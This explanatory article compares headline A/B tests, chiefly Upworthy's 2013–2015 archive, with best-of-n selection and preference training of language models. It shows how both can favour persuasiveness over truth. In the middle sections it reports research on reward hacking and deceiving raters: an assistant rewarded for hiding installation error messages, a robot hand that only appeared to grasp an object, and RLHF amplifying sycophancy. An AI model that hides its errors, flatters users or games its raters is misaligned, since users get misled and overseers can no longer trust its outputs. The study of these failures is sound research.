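# How best-of-n selection against human judgment favours persuasiveness over truthfulness

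## Testing messages on people and choosing among AI answers

Selection by audience response means preparing several versions of a message, measuring how people react to each, and keeping the version with the best reaction. For example, a newspaper editor shows each of four headlines for an article to a quarter of the site's visitors, then keeps the one that gets the most clicks. An AI system can similarly write sixteen answers to one question, use a scoring program to estimate how highly people would rate each, and show the user only the top-scoring answer. Neither process requires anyone to determine whether the winning message is true.

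### How a headline test works

The editor's procedure is an A/B test, an experiment that shows people different versions of something at random and compares their responses. Because each reader's headline is chosen at random, a difference in clicks must come from the headlines or from luck, and luck matters less as the number of readers grows. The usual measure is the click-through rate, the share of people shown a headline who click on it.

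*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) gives an example from the publisher Upworthy, which ran one article on gas drilling in New York under three headlines. The plainest, about a last chance to preserve the water supply, drew 15 clicks from 2,675 showings, a click-through rate of 0.56%. Another offered readers a way to help in under five minutes and reached 0.72%. The winner, which said that Yoko Ono was all that stood between New York and catastrophe, drew 34 clicks from 2,734 showings, or 1.24%. These click counts don't measure whether the claim about Ono was true.

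Publishers use the counts differently. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how Yahoo's front page gave every headline equal traffic for a set period, then showed the winner to all later readers. ProPublica's *Breaking the Black Box* reports that the New York Post showed two to five headlines at random until a favourite emerged. Some tools favour the leaders while the test is still running. The one described in Parse.ly's *headline testing process* accepts up to ten versions and steadily shows those that do well to more readers.

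### Best-of-n sampling, reward models and preference training

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. Best-of-n sampling uses this variation by generating n answers to a prompt, scoring them, and keeping the one with the highest score. In a typical case, from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidates for each prompt and the experimenters kept the one that scored highest. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) distinguishes scores that capture human preferences from scores that measure correctness in mathematics and programming. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no automatic check of correctness, so their answers have to be scored by human approval.

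A rater is a person who judges or compares answers, whether a company pays for the judgment or an ordinary user presses a thumbs-up button. No company can have people read sixteen drafts of every reply to every user, so developers train a reward model, a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Its training data usually consist of pairs. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number so that the differences between numbers match the raters' choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

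1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that about 73% of choices should go to A, and a lead of two points about 88%. The scale is purely relative. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer in such data is often merely the better of those on offer; every answer in the comparison may be wrong.

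A model can also replace an audience in predicting clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained a language model on records of past headline tests, then gave it new pairs of headlines with a clear winner. It picked the winner 86.5% of the time. The same model without that training, when asked which headline it would click, picked the winner 53.7% of the time.

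Best-of-n sampling leaves the underlying model as it was. Preference training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that its answers score higher on human approval. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break into three steps: developers collect people's judgments of a model's output, fit a reward model to those judgments, and then adjust the language model to earn more reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A model that has gone through this no longer needs sixteen drafts to produce something raters like, since its first draft already leans that way. There is also a halfway house. In what Lambert calls rejection sampling, developers run best-of-n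 on a large set of prompts and train the model on the winners. (Other authors use that name for best-of-n itself.)

Optimization pressure is how strongly these processes push towards high scores. In best-of-n it depends on n, and in training it depends on how long and how strongly the training runs. If the drafts are independent and no scores tie, the best of n lands on average at the n/(n + 1) point of the model's usual range of scores. That is the 80th percentile for four drafts, the 94th for sixteen, and the 99.9th for a thousand. A larger n therefore means relying on scores for more unusual answers.

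### Two errors that look alike

A false answer can win for two reasons. Raters may misjudge what is true (rater error), or the reward model may mispredict the raters (prediction error). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make nearly the same distinction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separating a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want from a mismatch between the reward model and the labels.

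Suppose a user asks a medical question, the system drafts a long, assured, wrong answer and a short, correct one, and the reward model scores the long one higher. If raters would also choose the long answer because they cannot see the mistake, the reward model has predicted their judgment correctly, and the error comes from that judgment. If raters would choose the short answer, and the reward model favours the long one only because long answers tended to win in its training data, the error comes from the reward model. Gao and colleagues identify answer length as a cue that can mislead a reward model in this way. A developer can distinguish the two cases by showing both answers to new raters and separately checking them against medical sources.

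More rating data reduces prediction error. Gao and colleagues measured this using a large reward model in place of human raters and treating its scores as the truth, so rater error could not arise. Smaller reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 of its comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, extra comparisons made them safer to optimize against. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar stand-in with up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided optimization pressure rises to match. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the improvement by only about 41%.

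Adding more raters does not correct an error that they share. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of spotting the correct answer, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. If the false answer is so persuasive that each rater's chance falls to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters makes the wrong verdict more certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the general point while discussing raters under stress. Independent errors around a stable judgment average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction does not. The paper's claim about stress is a hypothesis, but the statistical point applies to any bias that raters share.

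Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a version of this for raters who see only part of what an AI system did. One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no error message cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or tried the installation, failed and hid the message. A rater who assumes the best will end up rewarding the assistant for hiding the error. They show that if developers treat such ratings as though the raters had seen everything, even infinitely many comparisons lead to whatever behaviour looks best to the rater. Chatbot users are often in this position, for example when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to an answer put together from web pages they never opened.

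Casper and colleagues describe an early experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched flat images of the scene. Because the raters could not judge depth, the hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, where it only seemed to be grasping it. Raters can still miss serious errors when they have full information and ample time. Casper and colleagues cite another experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

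Raters can also know that an answer is inaccurate and still prefer it. Sycophancy is telling users what agrees with or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that a rater may favour an agreeing answer because it feels supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. They regard sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, which an accurate reward model will reproduce. On this view, the problem comes from the raters rather than the reward model, although it is slightly unfair to say that they "misjudge" the answers.

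### Where the two settings match and where they part

Headline tests and selection among AI answers both score many candidates on one kind of human response and keep the candidate with the highest score. Anything the score leaves out does not count towards the choice.

| | Headline test | Best-of-n sampling | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | A few headlines for one article | n answers to one prompt | Answers to many prompts |
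| Human response | Clicks | Ratings, usually predicted by a reward model | Ratings, usually predicted by a reward model |
| When people respond | Before reading the article | After reading an answer | After reading an answer |
| Who responds | Visitors without instructions | Paid raters with instructions, or users without | Paid raters with instructions, or users without |
| What the choice changes | One headline | One answer | Every later answer |

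Raters of AI answers seem better placed than visitors in headline tests, because they see the whole answer before judging it and can mark it down for a visible mistake. In the tests that Ye and colleagues describe, visitors saw only a headline, sometimes with a picture, until they clicked, so a poor article could not lower its own click-through rate. Clicks can also differ from considered opinions, since readers may dislike clickbait and click on it anyway, as Jung and An observe. Yet a reader who follows an overblown headline usually discovers the exaggeration within a minute, while someone who receives a plausible wrong answer may never discover the error, and will have rated the answer long before any harm appears.

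Developers, unlike editors, can give their raters instructions. Lambert describes the detailed documents that companies write for paid raters, which set out priorities and explain how to handle awkward cases. These documents can tell raters to look facts up, but raters may not do so, since many are paid a fixed sum per item and gain by hurrying, as Casper and colleagues point out. Users who rate answers get no instructions. They know better than any hired rater what they wanted from the answer, but they may also hold a belief that a correct answer would contradict. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models learn more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Chat applications do collect ratings this way, sometimes by showing a user two answers and asking which is better. Lambert compares this practice to the A/B tests used for other technology products.

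The two settings also differ in scale. Editors test only a handful of headlines, because each needs thousands of readers before its click-through rate is reliable, and news goes stale in a day or two. A reward model can score as many drafts as the computing budget allows; Gao and colleagues took n to 60,000 in one experiment. Selection errors also spread further with a reward model. A misleading headline that wins its test misleads the readers of one article, unless editors learn from it and write more like it. A reward model that favours overconfident answers does so on every prompt it scores, and preference training builds that bias into the language model's weights, which affects replies to questions that no rater saw.

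### Persuasiveness and truthfulness

Persuasiveness is how far a message moves people to believe, approve or act, whether or not it is true. Truthfulness is how far an answer's claims are correct when checked against evidence, which the rater may not have. The two can rise together, because good evidence makes a true answer more convincing. RLHF relies on the reasonable idea that people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. But a confident tone can make a false answer convincing too, and adopting that tone takes no effort.

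Keeping the top-rated answer can raise persuasiveness at the cost of truth, or it can raise both. Much depends on whether misleading answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. One simple measure is the reward gap, the average score of misleading or agreeing answers minus that of correct answers to the same prompt. A positive gap means that the scorer gives higher scores, on average, to the misleading or agreeing answers. Publishers and platforms that found they were rewarding the wrong thing often added a counter-metric, a second measure meant to reveal or offset the flaws of the main one. For example, an editor who suspects that the winning headline oversells its article can count how many readers leave within seconds of clicking.

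## When choosing the top-rated answer favours persuasion over truth

Suppose 20% of a model's draft answers to a question are misleading, and a reward model scores each draft. In the top tier, the highest-scoring tenth, 60% of drafts are misleading. Out of every 100 drafts, that leaves 14 misleading ones among the other 90, or 15.6%. Suppose also that within each tier, scores are unrelated to truth.

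Best-of-n sampling returns a top-tier answer whenever at least one of the n drafts falls in that tier. All n drafts miss it with probability 0.9^n, so the chance that the chosen answer misleads is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9^n) + 0.156 × 0.9^n.

With one draft, the rate is 0.06 + 0.14, or 20%. With four drafts it is 0.206 + 0.102, or about 31%, and with sixteen it is 0.489 + 0.029, or about 52%. With more drafts, it approaches the top tier's rate of 60%.

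By the same arithmetic, selection can also favour truth. If the overall rate of misleading drafts stays at 20% but only 5% of the top tier mislead, the rate among the other drafts is 21.7%.

| Drafts (n) | Chosen answer misleads, if 60% of the top tier does | Chosen answer misleads, if 5% of the top tier does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 31% | 16% |
| 16 | 52% | 8% |
| 64 | 60% | 5% |

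The model misleads equally often in both columns, and its drafts are no worse at n = 64 than at n = 1. Only the mix of high-scoring answers differs.

### Truthfulness, persuasiveness and luck in one score

Real scores mix several qualities. Let truthfulness and persuasiveness each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1, and let

score = truthfulness + 3 × persuasiveness.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so each trait of the winning draft rises by 1.77 times that trait's correlation with the score. If the two traits are independent, the score has variance 1 + 9 = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. Selection then still raises truthfulness, by 1.77 × 1/3.16 = 0.56 standard deviations, but it raises persuasiveness three times as much, by 1.77 × 3/3.16 = 1.68.

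Now suppose persuasive drafts tend to be less truthful, perhaps because caveats make an answer more accurate but less convincing. With a correlation of −0.5, the variance of the score falls to 1 + 9 − 3 = 7, and the covariance of truthfulness with the score becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Truthfulness now falls by about 0.33 standard deviations, while persuasiveness still gains 1.67. Selection lowers truthfulness whenever the correlation is below −1/3, or in general below −1/w, where w is the weight the score gives persuasiveness relative to truthfulness.

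In this model, n affects the size of the change but not its direction. The size grows slowly with n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the standard result that the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most √(2 log n). Doubling the effect of 16 drafts takes about three thousand drafts.

Luck is a third component of the score. A headline may happen to reach readers who like its subject, and an answer may happen to suit a quirk of the reward model. If the traits are again independent and luck adds variance 6, the score has variance 16 and a standard deviation of 4. The best of 16 drafts then scores about 7.1 points above average, but luck accounts for 6/16 of that lead. If new raters judge the winner, its expected lead drops to 4.4 points. Adding luck also reduces the gain in truthfulness from 0.56 to 0.44, because selection now partly favours lucky drafts.

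Economists call this disappointment the winner's curse. When bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) collects examples, including a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit in such experiments, while groups of six or seven lost money, as expected if a large overestimate is more likely with more bidders.

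The same thing happens in A/B tests. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes how far the winner's measured result is from its own true result and how far it is from the best true result among the options. An editor who wants to forecast clicks on the winning headline needs the first. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), accepting only apparent improvements makes the bias worse. If a change does harm of size e and is measured with a random error whose standard deviation is also e, it will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement overstates its value by 1.53e on average.

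Luck of this kind can't make truthfulness fall. Gao and colleagues prove that if a score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected true value always rises with the score, but by less than the score does. A fall requires another cause, such as a trait that raters reward and that tends to accompany falsehood, or errors that are concentrated among the very highest scores.

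### An exact rule for any trait

Shapira and colleagues give a formula that needs no bell curves. Let g be any trait of an answer, for example 1 if it misleads and 0 if it doesn't. Let U be the draft's score quantile, the share of the model's drafts that score no higher. Then best-of-n changes the average of g by

n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)),

where Cov is the covariance across the model's ordinary drafts. It is positive when g tends to be high where U^(n−1) is high.

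A draft wins if the other n − 1 all score below it, which happens with probability U^(n−1). Any of the n drafts could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of each possible answer by n · U^(n−1). With n = 16, an answer at the median becomes about 2,000 times rarer, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times more common, and one at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times more common. The multiplier averages exactly 1, so the change in the average of g equals the covariance of g with the multiplier. The proof assumes that no two drafts tie for first place. In the example with a 60% top tier and n = 16, the covariance of g with U^15 is 0.0199. Multiplying by 16 gives 0.32, so the misleading share rises from 20% to 52%.

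For preference training, Shapira and colleagues analyse the usual goal of earning a high reward without drifting too far from the original model. If training reached that goal perfectly, the average of g would change by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where r is the reward model's score, β measures optimization pressure, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's drafts. Actual training only approximates this. The two formulas have the same form, but best-of-n uses only the ranking of the drafts, whereas training also responds to the size of the differences. Stretching the top of the scale without changing the order would leave every best-of-n choice as it was, and could alter a trained model considerably.

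When β is small, the change is approximately β · Cov(g, r). For a yes-or-no trait, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, the change then has the same sign as the reward gap. Its size also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of the original model's drafts that have the trait. This factor is 0.25 when half the drafts agree with the user and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, so weak training has little effect on agreement if the original model almost never endorses the false belief.

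### How rater bias becomes a reward gap

A reward gap can come directly from the raters. Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. The bias comes from raters choosing between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, since comparing two answers from the same group cannot by itself favour either group.

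If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the reward gap equals the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, log(P/(1 − P)), averaged over all mixed pairs. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the log-odds are 0.41, so agreeing answers will score 0.41 points higher on average. If the choices do not fit the formula, the paper's result guarantees a positive gap only when the bias is large enough to outweigh the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

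Balancing the dataset politically would not remove a bias towards agreement. Raters may favour agreement both when one user asserts a claim and when another denies it, so the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues found that the public reward models they tested gave higher scores to agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

How often raters prefer agreeing answers can still wrongly predict whether training will increase or reduce agreement. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score 1, and the tenth is so obsequious that it scores −10. When comparing one answer of each kind, raters then choose the agreeing one about 66% of the time. Yet agreeing answers average −0.1, so very weak preference training would slightly reduce agreement. Best-of-n would increase it even with two drafts, because when one agrees and the other corrects,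 the agreeing one scores higher nine times in ten. The difference in average score is therefore a less reliable guide to the effect of best-of-n than to that of very weak training.

### When more pressure reverses the direction

As n or β grows, the outcome depends increasingly on a few extreme scores. Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which every answer of one kind scores 1, while answers of the other kind nearly always score 0 but occasionally score far higher. In a best-of-n version, each draft has a 50% chance of being misleading and scoring 1, a 49.5% chance of being truthful but dull and scoring 0, and a 0.5% chance of being truthful and outstanding and scoring 5. The chosen answer misleads unless at least one draft is outstanding or all of them are dull, so the probability of a misleading choice is 0.995^n − 0.495^n. This rises from 50% with one draft to 92% with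 four and is still 92% with sixteen, so a developer who tested only up to n = 16 would conclude that selection harms truth. The probability then falls to 61% with a hundred drafts and below 1% with a thousand.

Swapping the labels gives the more worrying case, in which selection helps at first and later does harm. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the average scores decide the contest when n is small and the spreads decide it when n is large. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

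n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of pairings, and wrong answers' scores also varied more in 71%. In one set of school mathematics problems, correct answers averaged −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, while wrong ones averaged −4.0 with a variance of 1.4. Based on those figures, the best wrong answer should start to outscore the best correct one at about 22 drafts, though pooled averages hide large differences between problems.

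Across the whole collection, accuracy kept rising with more drafts. With one small reward model, it rose from 32.6% at 32 drafts to 37.3% at 8,192. On the problems where Yano and colleagues observed the reversal, it rose from 15.8% to 16.3% at 256 drafts, then fell to 3.7% at 8,192. Average accuracy can therefore rise while selection becomes much worse on particular questions. The problems in the collection have answers that a program can check, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended questions to later work.

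### How far selection moves a model

Researchers often describe optimization pressure by how far a process has moved a model's answers from their original distribution. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become and averages it over the answers the new system gives. Since best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n · U^(n−1), and the average of log U among winners is −1/n, the distance is

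log n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance, calculated with natural logarithms, is 1.84 for n = 16 and 7.32 for n = 4,096. Multiplying the number of drafts by 256 makes it only about four times as large.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which many papers had used as an exact value, is an upper bound. It is close to exact only when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice among its n drafts. In their counterexample, a model can give only two equally likely answers, so best-of-n can at most make one of them certain. The distance then never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is therefore more accurate for long free-form answers than for multiple-choice letters.

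Developers can estimate the same divergence for a trained model, so they can place both methods on one scale. A trained model with a divergence of 7.3 has moved about as far as best-of-4,096 would move it, but it may not have gained as much reward or done as much damage. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model much farther than best-of-n for a comparable improvement, and they advise against using divergence to compare how hard the two methods optimize. Training can change wording without affecting the score, and a small change in the right place can greatly alter behaviour. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by reward-model score instead, the curves looked much more alike.

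Unlike training, best-of-n is also limited to what the original model already writes, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. If one draft in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the scorer, a set of 16 drafts has a 0.16% chance of including it, and a set of 4,096 has about a 34% chance. Preference training can make the trick routine after finding it once.

### Overoptimization of reward models

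The best-known measurements of this decline come from Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments with GPT-3-era models. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored those answers with the gold model. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

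With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is unrelated to the training pressure above). For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held.

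The formula resembles the bell-curve example with a downward bend added. For large n, both the expected maximum and d grow roughly with the square root of log n, so a normal model predicts a straight line in d. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between that line and the reward model's rising score as the effect of noise. They attribute most of the downward bend to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where cues such as length no longer indicate quality. The curve bent less with larger reward models. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on distance worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

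*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

Because the gold model's scores were treated as the truth, these curves measure only prediction error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. If wrong answers are persuasive, human approval could keep rising as truthfulness falls, and a chart of approval would show no peak.

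### Softened and regularized selection

Since 2025, theoretical work has concentrated on keeping the benefits of best-of-n without the decline. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases where the loss from an imperfect reward model grows at least in proportion to the model's error times √n, so quadrupling the number of drafts can double the loss. These are worst cases, but they rule out any general guarantee that more drafts are safe.

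One remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks each draft with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the draft's score. At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best λ or the best n. In one experiment they made the reward model wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a prompt. With about 50 or more drafts, a well-chosen λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than always taking the top score. Where the reward model's scores were consistently at odds with true quality, it was best to pick at random (λ = 0).

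HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as selection pressure grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose that, in the example with a 60% top tier, the top-scoring 0.001% of drafts all misled and the rest of the top 0.1% were all truthful. The misleading share of chosen answers would reach 57% at n = 50, drop to 5% at n = 5,000 and exceed 99% at n = 500,000. A developer can safely assume at most one turning point if quality changes direction at most once as scores rise. That may be common, but the developer would have to check it.

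Other methods limit how far selection can go. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that ordinary best-of-n is already optimal when judged by how often its answer beats a competing one, if n is tuned correctly. Its regularized version behaves like best-of-n with a cap on n, and its guaranteed performance doesn't fall as the system generates more drafts. Yano and colleagues instead stop drafting early. They fit two bell curves to the scores, assume that the higher one represents correct answers, and stop when they predict that wrong answers will take over. On the problems with a reversal, with a budget of 8,192 drafts, accuracy was 7.9% with early stopping and 3.7% without it.

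The evidence for softening is mixed outside language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models with 75 candidate actions and reports a modest benefit, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that a penalty on distance, measured by KL divergence, can also fail when reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. An extremely high score then most likely reflects one huge error rather than high quality.

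All these methods need information about true quality, and approval cannot provide it when the raters are mistaken. HedgeTune is calibrated on a sample of true scores. If those scores come from the same persuadable raters, it will find the setting that maximizes their approval. The early-stopping rule assumes that correct answers score higher on average, but persuasive falsehoods can make that assumption false.

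Softening the selection also leaves the balance between the traits unchanged. In the bell-curve example with independent traits, persuasiveness gains three times as much as truthfulness at every n. With a correlation of −0.5, any selection reduces truthfulness, so a developer who can adjust only the pressure protects truthfulness best by not selecting at all. Changing the score works better. If a separate check let the developer halve the weight on persuasiveness from 3 to 1.5, selecting from the same 16 drafts would raise truthfulness by 0.33 standard deviations instead of lowering it by 0.33. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose corrects the score in this way by subtracting points for endorsing a user's false belief.

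## Upworthy's headline tests, 2013 to 2015

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, ran best-of-n selection with an n of about four and real readers instead of a reward model. Its writers found and repackaged online material they thought deserved a larger audience, and visitors' clicks helped choose the headline. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes an early success in which Upworthy took a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and drew 17 million views. The new caption made no false claim, but it left out who was speaking and about what.

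### How editors picked a winner

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and tested only the most promising. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes the tests. Editors combined each headline with an image, and sometimes a line of text, into a "package". The website tested one story at a time, assigning each visiting browser session to one package at random and recording whether the visitor clicked. Packages sometimes sat at the bottom of a page, where some visitors never saw them, so the results measure the effect of offering a headline rather than of reading it.

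Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped a test when they felt they had enough information. Stopping this way gives a lucky headline more chances to look like a winner, which adds to the winner's curse. After a test, editors could publish a package, sometimes one that had not come first, or write new ones and test again. Upworthy's procedure therefore included human judgment before and after the readers' vote, which an automated best-of-n system usually lacks.

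### The archive and its randomization fault

The public archive covers 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015. It contains 32,487 experiments with 150,817 packages, which drew about 8.2 million clicks from 538 million showings. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) reports that the median test had four packages, 14,342 showings and 201 clicks, which works out to only about 50 clicks per package.

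Each row of the archive describes one package, giving its headline, a code for its image, the number of showings and clicks, and whether editors chose it for publication. The archive doesn't include the images or any information about individual readers. To discourage researchers from hunting for chance patterns, the archive's creators first released 4,873 tests for exploration, then shared another 22,743 with teams whose analysis plans had passed peer review.

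The creators, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), reported in *Author Correction* that 7,004 tests, or 22%, may not have been properly randomized. All of them ran between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The likely cause was a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. Upworthy's software was still choosing packages at random, but the cache probably served one package to everyone for a while and then another. If a celebrity's fans visited the site in the morning and other readers visited in the afternoon, two headlines could get different click-through rates because they had different audiences.

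A column named "problem" now flags these tests, and the creators advise anyone studying cause and effect to leave them out. They also worked with the researchers behind six published studies, and the Upworthy Research Archive reports that the fault did not materially affect any earlier finding.

### Negative words and group identity

Robertson and colleagues used the 22,743 confirmatory trials, which included about 105,000 variations and recorded 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million showings. They removed the many trials that varied only the image and merged duplicate headlines, which left 12,448 trials and 53,699 headlines, an average of 4.3 per trial. They counted positive and negative words using standard lists, then compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length, complexity and the age of the website.

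In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. At the average rate of 1.39%, one negative word added about 32 clicks per 100,000 showings. The effect of negative words was strongest in stories about government and the economy.

Robertson and colleagues measured how the odds of a click changed when a single emotion's share of the emotional words rose by one standard deviation. More sadness raised the odds by 0.7%, while more joy lowered them by 0.9%. More fear lowered them by 0.7%, although the team had predicted an increase. Anger had no statistically significant effect, and a further test could not establish that its effect was negligible. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which other people can see, than for clicking in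 private.

The negative-word result has held up better than the positive-word result. *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* (Reiss and Roggenkamp, 2025) reproduced both results from the original data. It then used two language models to score the meaning of whole headlines instead of counting listed words. Negative headlines still gained clicks, but positive ones no longer lost them. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) had also found a clear advantage for negative words and no statistically significant penalty for positive ones.

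Language about group identity produced larger differences. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) analysed 43,932 headlines shown 164 million times. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, language that draws attention to group identities raised it by 5.9%, and the two together raised it by 9.9%. Negativity about out-groups, meaning groups other than one's own, raised engagement by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for in-groups. The archive has no information about individual readers, so the division into in-groups and out-groups has to rest on assumptions about Upworthy's audience.

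### Curiosity gaps and simple wording

Upworthy was best known for the "curiosity gap" headline, which withholds enough information to make people click. Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether such headlines work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected they disagreed because researchers had sorted headlines into two kinds, curious or plain, when headlines vary by degree in how much information they give. They scored each headline by the average concreteness of its words, using published ratings in which "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62. The scores correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings of whole headlines.

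Across 8,977 tests, the effect of concreteness depended on how concrete the competing headlines were. When all the headlines were vague, the more concrete one got more clicks, with predicted click rates of 0.91% against 0.86% at the vaguest extreme. When all were concrete, the vaguer one got more clicks, with predicted rates of 1.17% against 1.06% at the most concrete extreme. Only 8.7% of tests fell in the range where adding detail helped, while 50.9% fell in the range where it hurt. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias caution that Upworthy's readers may have had an unusual taste for vagueness.

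Jung and An quote two headlines that show the pattern. The one that named Batman and his post-traumatic stress disorder had a click-through rate of 0.27%, while the one that mentioned only "this superhero" and "a mental illness" reached 1.20%. The Batman headline also ended in a question, which tended to reduce clicks at Upworthy.

The evidence on simple wording is less consistent. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, found that simpler headlines drew more clicks at both the Washington Post and Upworthy. The correlation between the difference in simplicity and the difference in clicks was tiny, at 0.055 for the Post and 0.022 for Upworthy.

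| Wording | Robertson and colleagues | Gligorić and colleagues | Shulman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| More negative words | More clicks | More clicks | Not a main measure |
| More positive words | Fewer clicks | No clear effect | Not a main measure |
| Longer headline | More clicks | More clicks | More clicks |
| Easier to read | Slightly more clicks in one model, no clear effect in another | No clear effect | More clicks |

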